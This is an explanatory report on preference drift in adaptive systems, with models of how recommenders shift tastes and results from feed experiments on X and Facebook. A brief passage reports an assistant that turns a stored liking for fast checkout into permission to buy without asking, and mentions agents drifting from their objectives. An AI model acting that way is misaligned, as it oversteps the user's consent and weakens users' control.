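# Preference drift in adaptive systems: how changing user preferences and changing system behaviour worsen outcomes over time

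## What can drift: the user, the system's picture of the user, and the system

Preference drift is change over time in what the users of a system want. It matters most for adaptive systems, which change their behaviour in response to data about their users. Examples include recommenders, which pick the videos, songs or products a person sees; pricing agents, which set prices and revise them as sales come in; and AI assistants that keep a memory of past conversations. All of them infer what people want from what people do. But preferences change, sometimes for reasons unrelated to the system, such as age, a new job or boredom, and sometimes because of what the system has shown, charged or said. A system fitted to what its users wanted last year can therefore serve them badly now.

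### The feedback loop

A hypothetical viewer, Ruth, watches a lot of cooking videos. Each time she visits a video site, the same cycle begins with the recommender observing her behaviour. YouTube's help page for video makers lists what its system uses: which videos a viewer watches, ignores or dismisses, how long she watches, what she searches for, likes and shares, and how she answers surveys. From these records, and those of viewers with similar histories, the recommender estimates how likely Ruth is to open each video it could offer. It then fills her homepage with a short ranked list, which researchers call a slate. Ruth opens a video about dumplings and scrolls past a football clip. The recommender adds her response to its data and updates its estimates, so the next slate is slightly different.

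A pricing agent runs through the same cycle, but it chooses a price instead of a slate. Its observations may be as coarse as units sold per day or much more detailed. Staff at the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) found that companies can use a shopper's precise location, browser history and mouse movements to set individual prices.

*Conjectural Variations in Competitive Dynamic Pricing*, a 2026 paper on sellers who learn demand by experiment, describes a simple agent of this kind. The agent varies the price a little, fits a straight line to the latest batch of sales, finds the price that would maximise revenue on that line, and moves part of the way towards it. Suppose the current price is £9, and the agent sells 70 units a day at £8 and 60 at £10. The fitted line is demand = 110 − 5 × price, and revenue on that line peaks at £11. An agent that moves half the distance sets the price at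 £10. Customers then buy, wait or go elsewhere, and their decisions determine the next batch of sales.

Agents like this have set real prices for years. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes how Liu and colleagues used one on Tmall, a Chinese shopping site, in field experiments that began in July 2018 and covered thousands of products. They first trained it on logs of prices set by human specialists and fixed rules, because learning from scratch on live customers would have lost money.

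This cycle is a feedback loop. The system's outputs shape what users do, which becomes its next training data, so errors can build on themselves. *Recommender Systems as Control Systems* (2026) describes how popular items grow more dominant with each round while rarely shown items stay obscure. If a video never appears in Ruth's slate, she can't click on it, so the data contain little to suggest that she would have liked it. The effects vary by recommender. *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops* (2025) reports that, in a simulated online shop, periodic retraining on purchases concentrated sales on fewer items under most of the recommenders tested, but made customers' purchases more alike under only some of them.

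### What a preference is, and what a click can show

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Preferences* (2006) treats a preference as a subjective comparative evaluation of the form "a person prefers X to Y". Below, "preference" means what a person wants, or would choose among options, at a given time.

A person's choices depend on the available options and her beliefs as well as on what she wants. In the encyclopedia's example, a polite dinner guest declines the last apple in the bowl but would have taken it if there had also been an orange. She likes apples equally in both cases. A person who buys fluoride toothpaste because she thinks it prevents cavities may stop buying it when she no longer believes this, though she wants healthy teeth as much as ever. Someone who tires of her usual mustard has changed in a different way, since she may have learned nothing new about it.

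Mood and habit are harder to separate from preference. After a bad day Ruth may prefer a comedy clip to anything more demanding, but her usual ranking returns by the next evening. Hunger has a similar effect, and the encyclopedia places such bodily effects close to preference change proper. A habit is something she does without deciding to, like opening the site at breakfast. But habits can produce tastes, since what people like to eat seems to depend partly on what they are used to eating.

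Choices depend on both beliefs and wants, so the same click can come from different wants. To predict what a user will do after she learns something new, a system has to identify which want led to the click. This counts against the behaviourist view of some economists, who reject the distinction between preference and choice and treat a preference as only a summary of a pattern of choices. On that view, a click could hardly misrepresent what a user wants.

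Most systems rely on engagement, meaning observable use such as clicks, watch time or purchases, which designers take as a sign of value to the user. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, compare the platform to a party host who refills a bowl of potato chips after seeing that a guest has emptied it, when the guest was hoping someone would take the bowl away.

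One model divides the viewer into an impulsive self and a reflective self. Each video has a probability p of appealing to the impulsive self. If it does, the viewer goes straight on to the next one. Otherwise the reflective self decides whether to stay. After each video there is a probability 1 − q that the reflective self has had enough, and from then on it gets nothing from watching. For example, if q = 0.8, the viewer wants 1/(1 − q) = 5 videos on average. She overshoots by an average of p/(1 − p) videos, so raising p from 0.5 to 0.9 lengthens her average session from six videos to fourteen, and all eight extra videos are unwanted. If a wanted video is worth twice what she could have got from the same time elsewhere, the shorter session leaves her better off and the longer one worse off. A viewer who foresees this stops visiting, but a platform that measured only session length would record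 steady improvement until she left.

How well engagement reflects what users want depends on the content. For *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) asked 806 Twitter users to rate the tweets that the site's engagement-based ranking chose for them, along with the most recent tweets from accounts they followed. Overall, users rated the chosen tweets slightly higher than the recent ones, by 0.06 standard deviations. Among political tweets, however, they rated the chosen ones 0.18 standard deviations lower. The 20 young adults whom Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026) interviewed for *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* often engaged with low-quality posts while wanting high-quality information. The sample was small and excluded people who showed no such gap, so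 the study can't show how common the gap is.

A system can also misread purchases. Someone who buys a pram for a friend doesn't need more prams, and a customer who doesn't buy a product at £11 may still want it and be waiting for a sale.

### Rewards, policies and horizons

How a system uses its estimates depends on how its designers score it. *Reward* is the score a system receives after an action, such as one point for each video watched to the end. A *policy* is the rule a system uses to choose its next action from what it has observed. A barista who pours the usual for regulars and asks newcomers what they want is following a policy. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) writes a recommender's policy as π, which takes the whole history of slates and choices and returns the next slate.

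*Reinforcement learning* trains a policy by trial and error to collect more reward, much as a commuter tries several routes to work and settles on the quickest. Lankireddy, Nair and Manjunath (2025) explain in *Influence of Recommender Systems on Users* that in a recommender trained this way, the algorithm is the learner and the users are the environment that supplies the reward.

The *optimisation horizon* is how many future steps of reward the system takes into account. A common way to set it is to maximise

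r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

where r₁ is the next reward and γ is a number from 0 up to, but usually short of, 1. With γ = 0 only the next reward counts, and the system is *myopic*. With γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps further on still counts for about a third of its face value. A fishmonger who passes off yesterday's fish as fresh does well on a horizon of one day and badly on a horizon of a year. Early pricing software mostly pursued short-term profit, according to *AIGP* (2026), a paper on e-commerce pricing, and developers have since turned to reinforcement learning to pursue longer-term goals. A longer horizon has a cost of its own, since a system that counts future reward may gain by making its users easier to satisfy.

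A *proxy* is a measurable quantity that a system optimises in place of what its designers care about, as when a school aims for exam marks because it cares about learning. By its own account, YouTube has repeatedly changed the proxies its recommender uses. It started with clicks, but by 2011 the company had noticed that people looking for Wimbledon highlights were clicking through video after video of fans talking about the match. It added watch time in 2012, and views immediately fell by 20%. But watch time counted late nights spent on random videos in full, even if viewers might later regret them. The company then began asking viewers to rate videos, and counted time as "valued" only when the rating was four or five stars out of five. Since most people skip the surveys, a model predicts the answers they would have given. These predictions are probably closer to what viewers want than clicks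 are, but they estimate survey answers, which are themselves a proxy.

### Three explanations for one fall in clicks

Suppose Ruth's recommender offered her 40 cooking videos a week in March and she opened 12. By September she was opening 3 a week. At least three things could have caused the drop.

Ruth's preferences may have changed. Perhaps she has learned the dishes she wanted to learn and has taken up running. That would be *natural preference change*, which would have happened without the system. YouTube is referring to this kind when it tells video makers that their audience's interests "will naturally evolve" and that its system adapts. Or perhaps six months of short comedy clips in her slate made her like such clips more and twenty-minute recipes less. That would be *induced preference change*, which the system's behaviour caused. Separating the two requires an estimate of what Ruth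 would have come to want without the system, which nobody observes. Carroll and colleagues approximate it by asking how her preferences would change under a recommender that picked videos at random.

The system's picture of Ruth may have become inaccurate while her interest in cooking videos stayed the same. Suppose her nephew used her account all summer while baking cakes. The recommender still offers 40 cooking videos a week, but most are now about icing, and she wants dumplings. Her record has become a *stale user model*, one that no longer matches her preferences. More often, a model goes stale because the user's preferences change and the record isn't updated. The design of many recommenders makes this more likely. Lankireddy and colleagues point out that standard methods assume preferences are fixed even while their own recommendations are changing them. An AI assistant can also come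 to read more into a stored preference than the user meant. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of assistants with persistent memory, describes how a user's liking for fast checkout can turn, over many exchanges, into permission to buy things without asking.

Or the system's behaviour may have changed. Ruth still wants what she wanted in March, and the system's record of her preferences is accurate, but repeated retraining on engagement has filled most of the homepage with short clips that nearly everyone opens. The recommender now offers her 10 cooking videos a week, and she opens 3 of them, the same share as before. If the designers meant the recommender to help viewers find what they value, this is *system drift*, the movement of a deployed system's behaviour away from what its designers intended.

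| What drifted | Ruth's wish for cooking videos | Cooking videos offered per week | Opened per week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (March) | Strong | 40 | 12 |
| Her preferences | Weak | 40 | 3 |
| The system's picture of her | Strong, but for other dishes than those offered | 40 | 3 |
| The system's behaviour | Strong | 10 | 3 |

We can't distinguish the September cases by counting clicks. Dividing clicks by offers identifies the last case, but only because the example holds everything else constant. A working recommender offers fewer cooking videos when clicks on them fall, so a real loss of interest would also lead to fewer offers. Distinguishing the cases requires other evidence, such as Ruth's own account or a comparison with viewers randomly kept on an older version of the system.

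One kind of drift can also cause another. If the recommender offers Ruth icing and she ignores it, the system may record that she has lost interest in cooking and stop showing her dumplings as well as cakes. After a few months without them, she may really lose interest in cooking, which would make the mistaken record accurate.

An average over many users can also change because different people are using the system. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) distinguishes this from a change in a given user's interests. If the keenest cooks leave the site, average clicks on cooking videos fall although nobody's tastes have changed.

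### "Preference drift" in AI agents

*VitaBench 2.0* (2026), a test for personal assistants, uses "preference drift" for users who gain, modify or drop preferences over time, which is the sense used here. *Does overwork make agents Marxist?* applies the term to AI agents themselves. In 3,680 sessions, its experimenters gave language models either light work or work that was repeatedly rejected without explanation, then surveyed their political attitudes. After the repeated rejections, the models' answers expressed somewhat less faith in the legitimacy of the system they worked under, a shift of roughly 2% to 5% along the scale. The experimenters put "preferences" in quotation marks because the models may only have been adopting the persona of a disgruntled worker.

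In *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, Arike, Donoway and colleagues define goal drift as an agent's tendency to deviate from its original objective over time. Newer models resist it better. Those tested in *Inherited Goal Drift* mostly kept to their objective under adversarial pressure in a simulated stock-trading task, but their robustness was brittle. This report classes changes in an agent's own goals or expressed attitudes as system drift, and uses "preference drift" only for changes in users' preferences.

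## How a system's choices change what people want

In one of the September cases above, six months of short comedy clips made Ruth like comedy more. Repetition sometimes has that effect, but it can also bore people. A feed can also change what a viewer wants without making any clip more enjoyable, by convincing her that little else is available. Psychologists and economists have models of each process. Most consist of an update rule, a formula that calculates a person's preferences at the next step from her current preferences and what the system has just shown her.

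### Exposure, surprise and habit

People tend to like things more as they become familiar, which psychologists call the *mere-exposure effect*. *Towards Psychologically-Grounded Dynamic Preference Models* (Curmei, Haupt and colleagues, 2022) reviews the evidence, much of which comes from meaningless stimuli such as Japanese characters shown to people who can't read them. One experiment closer to advertising used pictures of plausible but fictitious products. Each extra viewing raised people's ratings of a product's proportions by about 0.2 points on a seven-point scale. When the presentation drew attention to how unfamiliar the product was, the gain shrank to 0.03 points.

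To turn the effect into a rule, Curmei and colleagues describe the user's preferences by a vector π and each item by a vector v, with one number per feature of the content. After each item,

π_next = π + γ(v − π)

so her preferences move a fraction γ of the way towards whatever she has just seen, whether or not she liked it. Suppose Ruth's taste for comedy stands at 0.2, each clip has a comedy value of 1, and γ = 0.1. One clip raises her taste to 0.28, and ten raise it to 0.72. However many clips follow, it never passes 1.

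*Operant conditioning* is the tendency to repeat actions that brought a reward. In the corresponding rule, the user compares each item with a running average of her past ratings. An item that beats the average pulls her preferences towards it, and one that falls short pushes them away, by an amount that grows with the size of the surprise. (Shoppers judge prices against a similar yardstick, the reference price, which is the price they have come to regard as normal.)

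If a recommender always serves the item with the highest predicted rating, this rule makes a user's interests surge and then collapse. A pleasant item raises her taste for it, so the recommender serves it again, and each new rating beats the average. Once the average catches up, a single disappointing rating turns the surprise negative. The recommender keeps serving the item, her ratings fall faster than the average, and her interest drops to almost nothing until something else happens to please her. Curmei and colleagues know of no such swings in the psychological literature, so the rule may be wrong. They didn't test any of their rules on data from a deployed recommender.

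Habits depend on what a person does rather than on what she sees. *Online Recommendations for Agents with Discounted Adaptive Preferences* (Agarwal and Brown, 2024) gives a general model of changing preferences that fits habits well. In the model, a user's memory consists of shares that add up to one, such as 30% comedy and 70% cooking, and each new choice multiplies the weight of all older ones by a factor γ. With γ = 0.8 and a long history, choosing one comedy clip raises the comedy share to 0.8 × 30% + 20% = 44% and lowers the cooking share to 56%. If the user's liking for an item rises with its share of her memory, each choice makes the same choice more likely next time.

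### Satiation and adaptation

A song that pleases on the first hearing may grate by the fifth. Leqi, Kılınç-Karzan and colleagues (2020), in *Rebounding Bandits for Modeling Satiation Effects*, model this decline with a satiation level s, which rises with each play and fades with rest:

s_next = γ(s + played)
enjoyment = b − λs

Here "played" is 1 if the system has just played the song and 0 if it hasn't, b is the enjoyment of the song when fresh, γ is the share of satiation that persists to the next step, and λ sets how much satiation reduces enjoyment. With b = 3, γ = 0.5, λ = 3 and no random variation, four plays in a row yield enjoyment of 3, 1.5, 0.75 and 0.375. If the system then skips the song for one step, the next play yields about 1.6, and a longer rest brings enjoyment back towards 3. Repeated plays make the listener want the song less for a while without changing b.

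*Hedonic adaptation* is a return to a personal baseline after any change in happiness. Curmei and colleagues write it as

π_next = π + γ(baseline − π)

and what the system shows doesn't appear in the formula at all. If Ruth's baseline includes little comedy, whatever taste for it the recommender has added will fade. In simulations that combined adaptation with exposure, users' preferences still moved, but less far and with a bias towards the baseline.

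The evidence for adaptation in media use covers short periods. In one study, listeners' happiness with a song was 15 points lower on a 100-point scale after a minute than after ten seconds, though satiation could explain the drop as well as adaptation does. In another, students' happiness with a sticker they had chosen fell by 4.5 points in three days. Neither result is strong evidence of what happens over months of recommendations.

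### Beliefs, and preferences that are easier to satisfy

A recommender can also change what a person expects to find. The simulated users in Carroll and colleagues' experiments base their expectations of future slates on the current one. They expect each kind of content in proportion to the cube of its current share, which is a crude model of availability bias, the tendency to overestimate whatever comes easily to mind. A user shown a slate of 60% comedy and 40% cooking therefore expects 77% comedy and 23% cooking. She may stop looking for recipes even though she likes them as much as before.

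Expectations have a more lasting effect if people fit their tastes to them. Bernheim, Braghieri and colleagues (2021), in *A Theory of Chosen Preferences*, propose that people adopt worldviews, which shape how they judge their experiences. A person considering a new worldview asks how good life would seem once she had adopted it, but also how good that life seems to her now. A trait called *mindset flexibility* sets the weight of each judgement. In their online appendix, Bernheim and colleagues write the value of a worldview and the action that goes with it as

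(1 − λ) × U(new worldview, action) + λ × U(current worldview, action)

where U is the person's satisfaction and a high λ means an inflexible mind.

Suppose Ruth is a cooking enthusiast who gets 4 units of satisfaction from hunting for recipes in a feed that contains few of them. She would get 2 from comedy with her current tastes, or 8 if she became a comedy fan. Converting is worth 8(1 − λ) + 2λ = 8 − 6λ to her, so she converts whenever λ is below 2/3. If the recommender makes recipes even harder to find, so that hunting yields only 3, she converts whenever λ is below 5/6.

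This comparison looks only one step ahead. Bernheim and colleagues also analyse people who foresee their own changes of mind. Such a person keeps her worldview if λ is high enough and no other worldview would make her favourite action more enjoyable. But she eventually adopts another worldview if it makes every action more enjoyable, and does so in several steps if λ is high.

The theory accounts for sour grapes, the habit of disliking what one can't have. It is less clear whether it describes people scrolling through a feed. Carroll and colleagues adapted it for their simulated users, with λ = 0.9 and the exaggerated expectations described above. Curmei and colleagues object that Carroll's group never discusses whether the effect is relevant to recommenders.

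### Interest as a dynamical system

Small changes in a user's taste can add up or cancel out over thousands of steps, depending on how the recommender responds to them. *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues, 2019) models this process as a dynamical system. It represents a user's interest in an item as a number μ, which is large and positive if she is keen on the item and negative if she dislikes it. Each time she is shown the item, μ changes by an amount that depends on its present value and on chance.

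Interest is *weakly degenerate* if, with probability 1, its distance from its starting value eventually exceeds any bound, even if it later returns. It is *strongly degenerate* if, with probability 1, the distance eventually exceeds any bound and stays above it. For example, if interest rises by 1 each time a fair coin lands heads and falls by 1 each time it lands tails, it will eventually reach every level but will also keep returning to its starting value, so it is weakly but not strongly degenerate.

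Jiang and colleagues separate the user from the recommender by first supposing that the system shows a single item forever. Their first theorem gives conditions for weak degeneracy, in which the user's interest in the item eventually leaves any finite range. Apart from a technical continuity condition, the theorem requires only a threshold at or above which interest always has some chance of rising, and at or below which it always has some chance of falling. The proof shows that, from every point in the range, a long enough run of moves in one direction would carry interest out, and that the probability of such a run never drops below some positive minimum. Because the item is shown forever, such a run is certain to happen eventually.

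The second theorem adds two conditions. The first is that no single change in interest exceeds a fixed size. The second is that each showing raises interest on average by at least a fixed amount once interest is high enough, and lowers it on average by at least a fixed amount once it is low enough. Interest then goes to plus or minus infinity with probability 1, because over time the steady average change outweighs random variation.

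In the simulation that accompanies the theorems, a user whose interest in an item is μ clicks on it with probability 1/(1 + e^(−μ)). Her interest rises by δ if she clicks and falls by δ if she doesn't. At μ = 2 she clicks 88% of the time, so her interest rises by an average of 0.76δ per showing, and at μ = −2 it falls by the same amount. The second theorem therefore applies when δ is positive. But Jiang and colleagues draw δ at random between −0.01 and 0.01 for each item and apply the theorem to them all. When δ is negative, a click lowers interest, and high interest tends to fall back. Interest in such an item is still weakly degenerate, because an unlikely run of responses can carry it to any level given unlimited time. So weak degeneracy alone is a poor sign that someone's tastes will change much in practice.

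### The linear rule

The simplest version leaves chance out. Each showing changes interest to

μ_next = (1 + k)μ + b

With k = 0.05 and b = 0, interest moves 5% further from zero with each showing, so repeated showings drive apart two users who both start close to indifference. A user who starts at 0.2 reaches 0.2 × 1.05⁵⁰ ≈ 2.29 after 50 showings, and her probability of clicking rises from 55% to 91%. A user who starts at −0.2 reaches about −2.29, and her probability falls from 45% to 9%.

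The outcome depends on the sign of k. If k lies between −2 and 0, interest settles at −b/k. With k = −0.05 and b = 0.05, the user who starts at 0.2 reaches 0.94 after 50 showings and never passes 1, so her probability of clicking never exceeds 73%. These values give the mere-exposure rule of Curmei and colleagues, with γ = 0.05 and an item value of 1. The same formula can therefore describe liking that grows with familiarity either without limit or until it levels off.

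### Five recommenders and 5,000 steps

Jiang and colleagues simulated a recommender that showed a user five of 100 items at each of 5,000 steps. The user's starting interests lay between −1 and 1. She considered each item separately and could click on all, some or none of the five. The researchers compared five algorithms over 30 runs. They measured the speed of degeneration as the distance between the user's current and starting interests, divided by the number of steps.

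| Speed of degeneration | Algorithm | Items it serves |
|---|---|---|
| Fastest | Optimal Oracle | Those with the highest δ |
| Second | Oracle | Those with the highest true current interest |
| Third | Thompson sampling | Those with the highest guessed click rate, where the guesses are random but vary less as feedback accumulates |
| Fourth | Upper confidence bound (UCB) | Any never shown before, then those with the highest observed click rate plus a bonus for rarely shown items |
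| Slowest | Random | Five picked at random |

Under every algorithm except Random, both the slate and the user's strongest interests soon narrowed to five items. Much of the difference in how fast interests change comes from how often each item appears. Over 5,000 steps, Random shows an item about 250 times, so interest in it can move by at most about 2.5, compared with 50 for an item that appears in every slate.

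The Oracle combines a perfectly accurate picture of the user with a *greedy* policy, one that always serves the items with the highest predicted interest. This combination, which many designers would regard as ideal, reinforces the user's strongest interests. She is most likely to click the items she likes most, each click raises her interest further, and the higher interest keeps those items in the slate. A less accurate system sometimes shows other items, which slows the process.

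The formal argument relies on what Jiang and colleagues call the *surfacing assumption*, which is that, given enough time, the items in which interest grows fastest rise to the top of the ranking. After that, serving the top five, as the Oracle does, drives interest further from its starting point faster than any other choice. The Optimal Oracle serves the fastest-growing items from the first step, without waiting for them to surface, and in the long run it also gets the most clicks this way.

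Surfacing explains an odd result about random exploration, the practice of sometimes showing items that don't rank highest. In runs of 20,000 steps, adding a little noise to the Oracle's ranking sped up degeneration, but adding more slowed it down again. Without noise, the Oracle can get stuck on items that started high but grow slowly.

Suppose a slate has one place, interest in item A is 0.9 with δ = 0.002, and interest in item B is 0.7 with δ = 0.009. The Oracle shows A every time, so interest in B never changes. If random noise between −0.5 and 0.5 is added to each score, B appears about a third of the time. Each showing of B raises interest in it by 0.003 on average, more than three times the gain from showing A, so B overtakes A and then fills the slate most of the time. But with a lot of noise, the ranking hardly matters and the Oracle behaves like Random.

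Lankireddy and colleagues analyse a different model, in which users' preferences shift towards what the system recommends. They too find that exploration matters, because algorithms that rely more heavily on their current estimates can polarise users.

A growing pool of items can prevent degeneration because, in this model, interest in an item changes only when the system shows it. If a slate has five places and no item may appear more than 50 times, the system needs one new item every ten steps. Jiang and colleagues tested this with runs of 10,000 steps in which the pool stayed at 100 items, grew with the square root of time, or gained five items per step. Square-root growth stopped degeneration under Random and, apart from a slight upward drift, under UCB. Thompson sampling needed five new items per step. UCB has to show every new item before it repeats an old one, so at five new items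 per step it never repeats an item.

Both Oracles degenerated at every rate of growth because neither limits how often an item appears. New items help only if the algorithm shows them. A large but fixed pool only delays degeneration. With 10,000 items, UCB needs 2,000 steps to show each item once, and then it starts to repeat them. A larger pool made degeneration worse for the Oracles because it was more likely to contain items with a high δ.

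### Can interest keep growing?

Curmei and colleagues criticise this kind of model for its implausible prediction that interest in one type of content can grow without limit. They are right if the model is taken literally, but it is easy to repair. Jiang and colleagues show that their results also hold on a scale with a floor and a ceiling, where degeneration means approaching one end. The probability of a click is one such scale. In the linear example, 50 more showings would multiply interest by eleven, to about 26, but raise the probability of a click only from 91% to almost 100%. It matters more whether repeated showings push interest towards an extreme or let it settle somewhere in between.

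A recommender can influence users' preferences even when those preferences are bounded. Curmei and colleagues prove that preferences stay bounded under any mixture of their exposure, surprise and adaptation rules. But when their simulated recommender repeatedly showed one item to users whose preferences followed the mere-exposure rule, those preferences converged on that item.

Satiation is a more serious challenge because it reverses the feedback. If several items are equally good and equally quick to tire the user, a greedy system rotates through them, and Leqi and colleagues prove that no other order gives more total enjoyment. With satiation, the policy that narrowed the slate to five items in the earlier simulation spreads showings evenly. But this depends on the items being alike. In the song example with λ = 1 instead of 3, enjoyment of the favourite never falls below 2 however often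 it plays, so a greedy system would never switch to a song worth 1.5. The model also assumes that enjoyment always recovers to a fixed level, which rules out lasting changes of taste. Satiation over hours and growing familiarity over months could both occur, and the outcome would then depend on their relative strength, which neither paper measured.

Jiang and colleagues also leave out another limit, competition for attention. They treat items as independent, so a user can grow keener on all of them at once. Xu, Tan and colleagues (2022), in *Dynamic Causal Collaborative Filtering*, object that this assumption contradicts collaborative filtering, a standard technique that relies on similarities between users and between items. In Agarwal and Brown's model, the user picks exactly one item from each menu, with a probability equal to its score divided by the menu's total score, so a higher score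 for comedy makes her less likely to pick cooking. Scores also have a floor, which represents the user's own willingness to explore. If scores run from 0.1 to 1, a favourite on a five-item menu can get at most 1/1.4, or 71%, of her choices, which happens when it scores 1 and the other four items score 0.1.

A recommender decides which items a user sees, and that selection can narrow even if her tastes stay the same. Xu and colleagues consider a system that recommends only the kinds of item found in a user's recent history. If she accepts only recommended items, a kind that drops out of that history can never return, and eventually only one kind remains. This narrowing never happens to a user who ignores the recommendations.

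In *Echo Chambers in Collaborative Filtering Based Recommendation Systems*, Noordeh, Levin and colleagues (2020) found similar narrowing in a simulation based on real film ratings. Within ten rounds, the average distance between recommended films, a measure of how much their content differed, fell from 6.75 to 6.30. But the simulated users watched whatever the system recommended and gave exactly the ratings it had predicted, so the result can't show that recommendations change tastes. Showing that requires measurements on people, such as experiments on whether displaying a rating shifts viewers' own ratings.

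A recommender that shows users a varied feed may still be changing their tastes. Curmei and colleagues built a recommender that serves only items in the direction a user's preferences have just moved. They compared it with a standard method that achieves the best possible trade-off between engagement and diversity when tastes are fixed. On simulated users whose tastes followed the mere-exposure rule, the new recommender scored higher on both engagement and diversity, because it kept shifting their preferences towards new content.

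## What experiments on real users have found

The models of exposure and satiation predict how a person's tastes change with what she sees, but few experiments on people measure *tastes*, such as how much someone enjoys a film. Most either record *behaviour*, such as which videos people pick, or survey *attitudes*, usually political ones, because the researchers wanted to know whether social media polarises voters. Tastes, behaviour and attitudes can each change without the others.

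Most of these studies report effects in standard deviations, a measure of how widely people's answers differ. If answers follow a bell curve, an effect of 0.1 standard deviations moves a person from the 50th percentile to the 54th, and an effect of 0.36 to the 64th.

### Ratings, films and shopping

Early evidence on tastes comes from research on anchoring, the tendency of judgements to shift towards a number seen beforehand. In *Do Recommender Systems Manipulate Consumer Preferences?*, Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues (2013) ran three laboratory experiments. In two of them, people saw a recommender's predicted rating for a television programme, watched the programme and then rated it. Their ratings moved towards the prediction, even though the researchers had manipulated it. The third experiment used jokes, and the shift grew in proportion to the manipulation. The effect also depended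 on how reliable people thought the recommender was, so the number alone didn't cause it.

People gave their ratings straight away, so the ratings don't show how long the effect lasts. They may have enjoyed the programme more, or only reported that they did. Either way, a deployed recommender would store the shifted rating as evidence of the viewer's taste.

Field studies of entertainment and shopping sites mostly measure behaviour. *The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (Zielnicki, Aridor and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which personalised recommendations increased consumption on sites including YouTube, Spotify and the furniture retailer Wayfair. The researchers, most of them Netflix employees, studied two million of the company's US users and about 7,000 titles. They fitted a model that predicts what a user will watch from her viewing history and homepage, and checked it against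 an experiment that randomly varied the mix of recommendations.

According to the model, recommending a title to an average user triples her chance of watching it. Netflix, however, chooses which users to recommend each title to. Zielnicki and colleagues compared a user chosen for a recommendation with an average user who didn't see the title recommended, and divided the difference in their chances of watching it into three parts. About 51% arose because the chosen user was likelier to watch the title anyway, 42% because a recommendation influences her more than it would an average user, and only 7% from the effect a recommendation would have on an average user. On these figures, the recommender works mainly by finding the right viewers. The model lets preferences shift with viewing history, but the study didn't test whether watching one title creates a taste for the next.

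### Switching X's algorithm on and off

In 2023, users of X, formerly Twitter, could choose between two feeds. The chronological feed showed posts from accounts they followed, newest first. The default algorithmic feed reordered these posts and added some from other accounts. For *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (2026), Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues paid active US users that summer to stay on a randomly assigned feed for about seven weeks. Of the 4,965 who finished, 1,206 had previously used the chronological feed and 3,759 the algorithmic one, so some participants switched the algorithm on and others switched it off.

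The table compares users who switched with similar users who did not. The first row shows behaviour, mostly self-reported, and the other rows show attitudes.

| Outcome | Effect of switching on (standard deviations) | Effect of switching off (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement with X | +0.14 | −0.06 |
| Conservative policy priorities | +0.11 | +0.04 |
| Belief that investigating Donald Trump was unacceptable | +0.08 | 0.00 |
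| Pro-Kremlin views on the war in Ukraine | +0.12 | +0.01 |
| All policy and news attitudes combined | +0.12 | +0.02 |
| Partisanship and affective polarisation | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Every effect of switching on is statistically significant except the one in the last row, and none of the effects of switching off is significant. Neither switch changed *affective polarisation*, the gap between how warmly people feel towards their own party and towards the other one.

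Of the users who switched the algorithm on, 25% thought the criminal investigations into Trump were unacceptable, compared with 20% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. Not all these attitudes are strictly preferences, since an opinion about a criminal investigation may depend on beliefs about the facts.

Three times as many participants started on the algorithm as on the chronological feed, and the estimate for their combined attitudes is precise enough to rule out a shift back of 0.12, so the lack of reversal isn't due to too little data. Gauthier and colleagues suggest that the accounts people follow explain it. A browser extension recorded the first 100 posts that several hundred participants would see in each feed. The algorithm raised the share of conservative posts from 14.6% to 17.1% and the share from political activists from 21.5% to 27.3%, while cutting the share from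 news outlets from 26.7% to 11.3%. Users who switched it on also became more likely to follow at least one conservative account (11.7%, against 8.0% of those who didn't switch).

Those choices would still affect what users see if they went back to the chronological feed. Gauthier and colleagues compared what participants would have seen in their chronological feeds at the end of the experiment. The share of posts from conservative accounts was 9 percentage points higher for users who had switched the algorithm on.

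This explanation is plausible, but nobody in the experiment switched the algorithm on and then off again, so the researchers didn't observe the persistence directly. The two groups also differed from the start, because users had to seek out the chronological feed. Those who did may care more about controlling what they see, or react differently to what the algorithm shows them. The asymmetry remained after the researchers reweighted the groups to match on characteristics such as age and education, but reweighting can't correct for unmeasured traits.

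It is also unclear whether the users' opinions have changed for good or depend on a continuing supply of posts from the new accounts. If they depend on those posts, unfollowing the accounts might undo the change.

### The earlier results from Facebook and Instagram

During the 2020 US election, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023), in *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior*, moved consenting Facebook and Instagram users from algorithmic to chronological feeds for three months. Users spent much less time on the platforms and saw more political and untrustworthy content while using them, but their political knowledge, affective polarisation and issue polarisation didn't change significantly.

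These users were switching an algorithm off, so the result agrees with the one from X. The algorithm could already have influenced whom they followed before the experiment began.

Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023), in *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, kept the algorithm but demoted posts from friends, pages and groups that shared a user's political leaning. Over the three months of the experiment, which included 23,377 Facebook users, such posts made up 36.2% of what the treated group saw and 53.7% of what the control group saw. The change had no detectable effect on any of the eight attitude measures the researchers had chosen in advance, and they could rule out effects of 0.12 standard deviations or more in either direction. The combined shift on X was also 0.12 standard deviations, and a slightly smaller effect could have gone undetected on Facebook,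 so the two findings conflict less than they seem to.

When like-minded posts were demoted, treated users engaged with a larger share of the ones they still saw. They may have kept their taste for such posts, or the demotion may have left only the most appealing ones.

In a third Meta experiment, researchers removed reshared posts from Facebook feeds, which cut political news by more than half. The change reduced participants' knowledge of the news but, according to the science news site Scimex, had no significant effect on their polarisation.

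All three experiments took something away from users. Nyhan and colleagues reduced like-minded content partly for ethical reasons, because they suspected that more of it might do harm, so their results can't show what an increase would have done.

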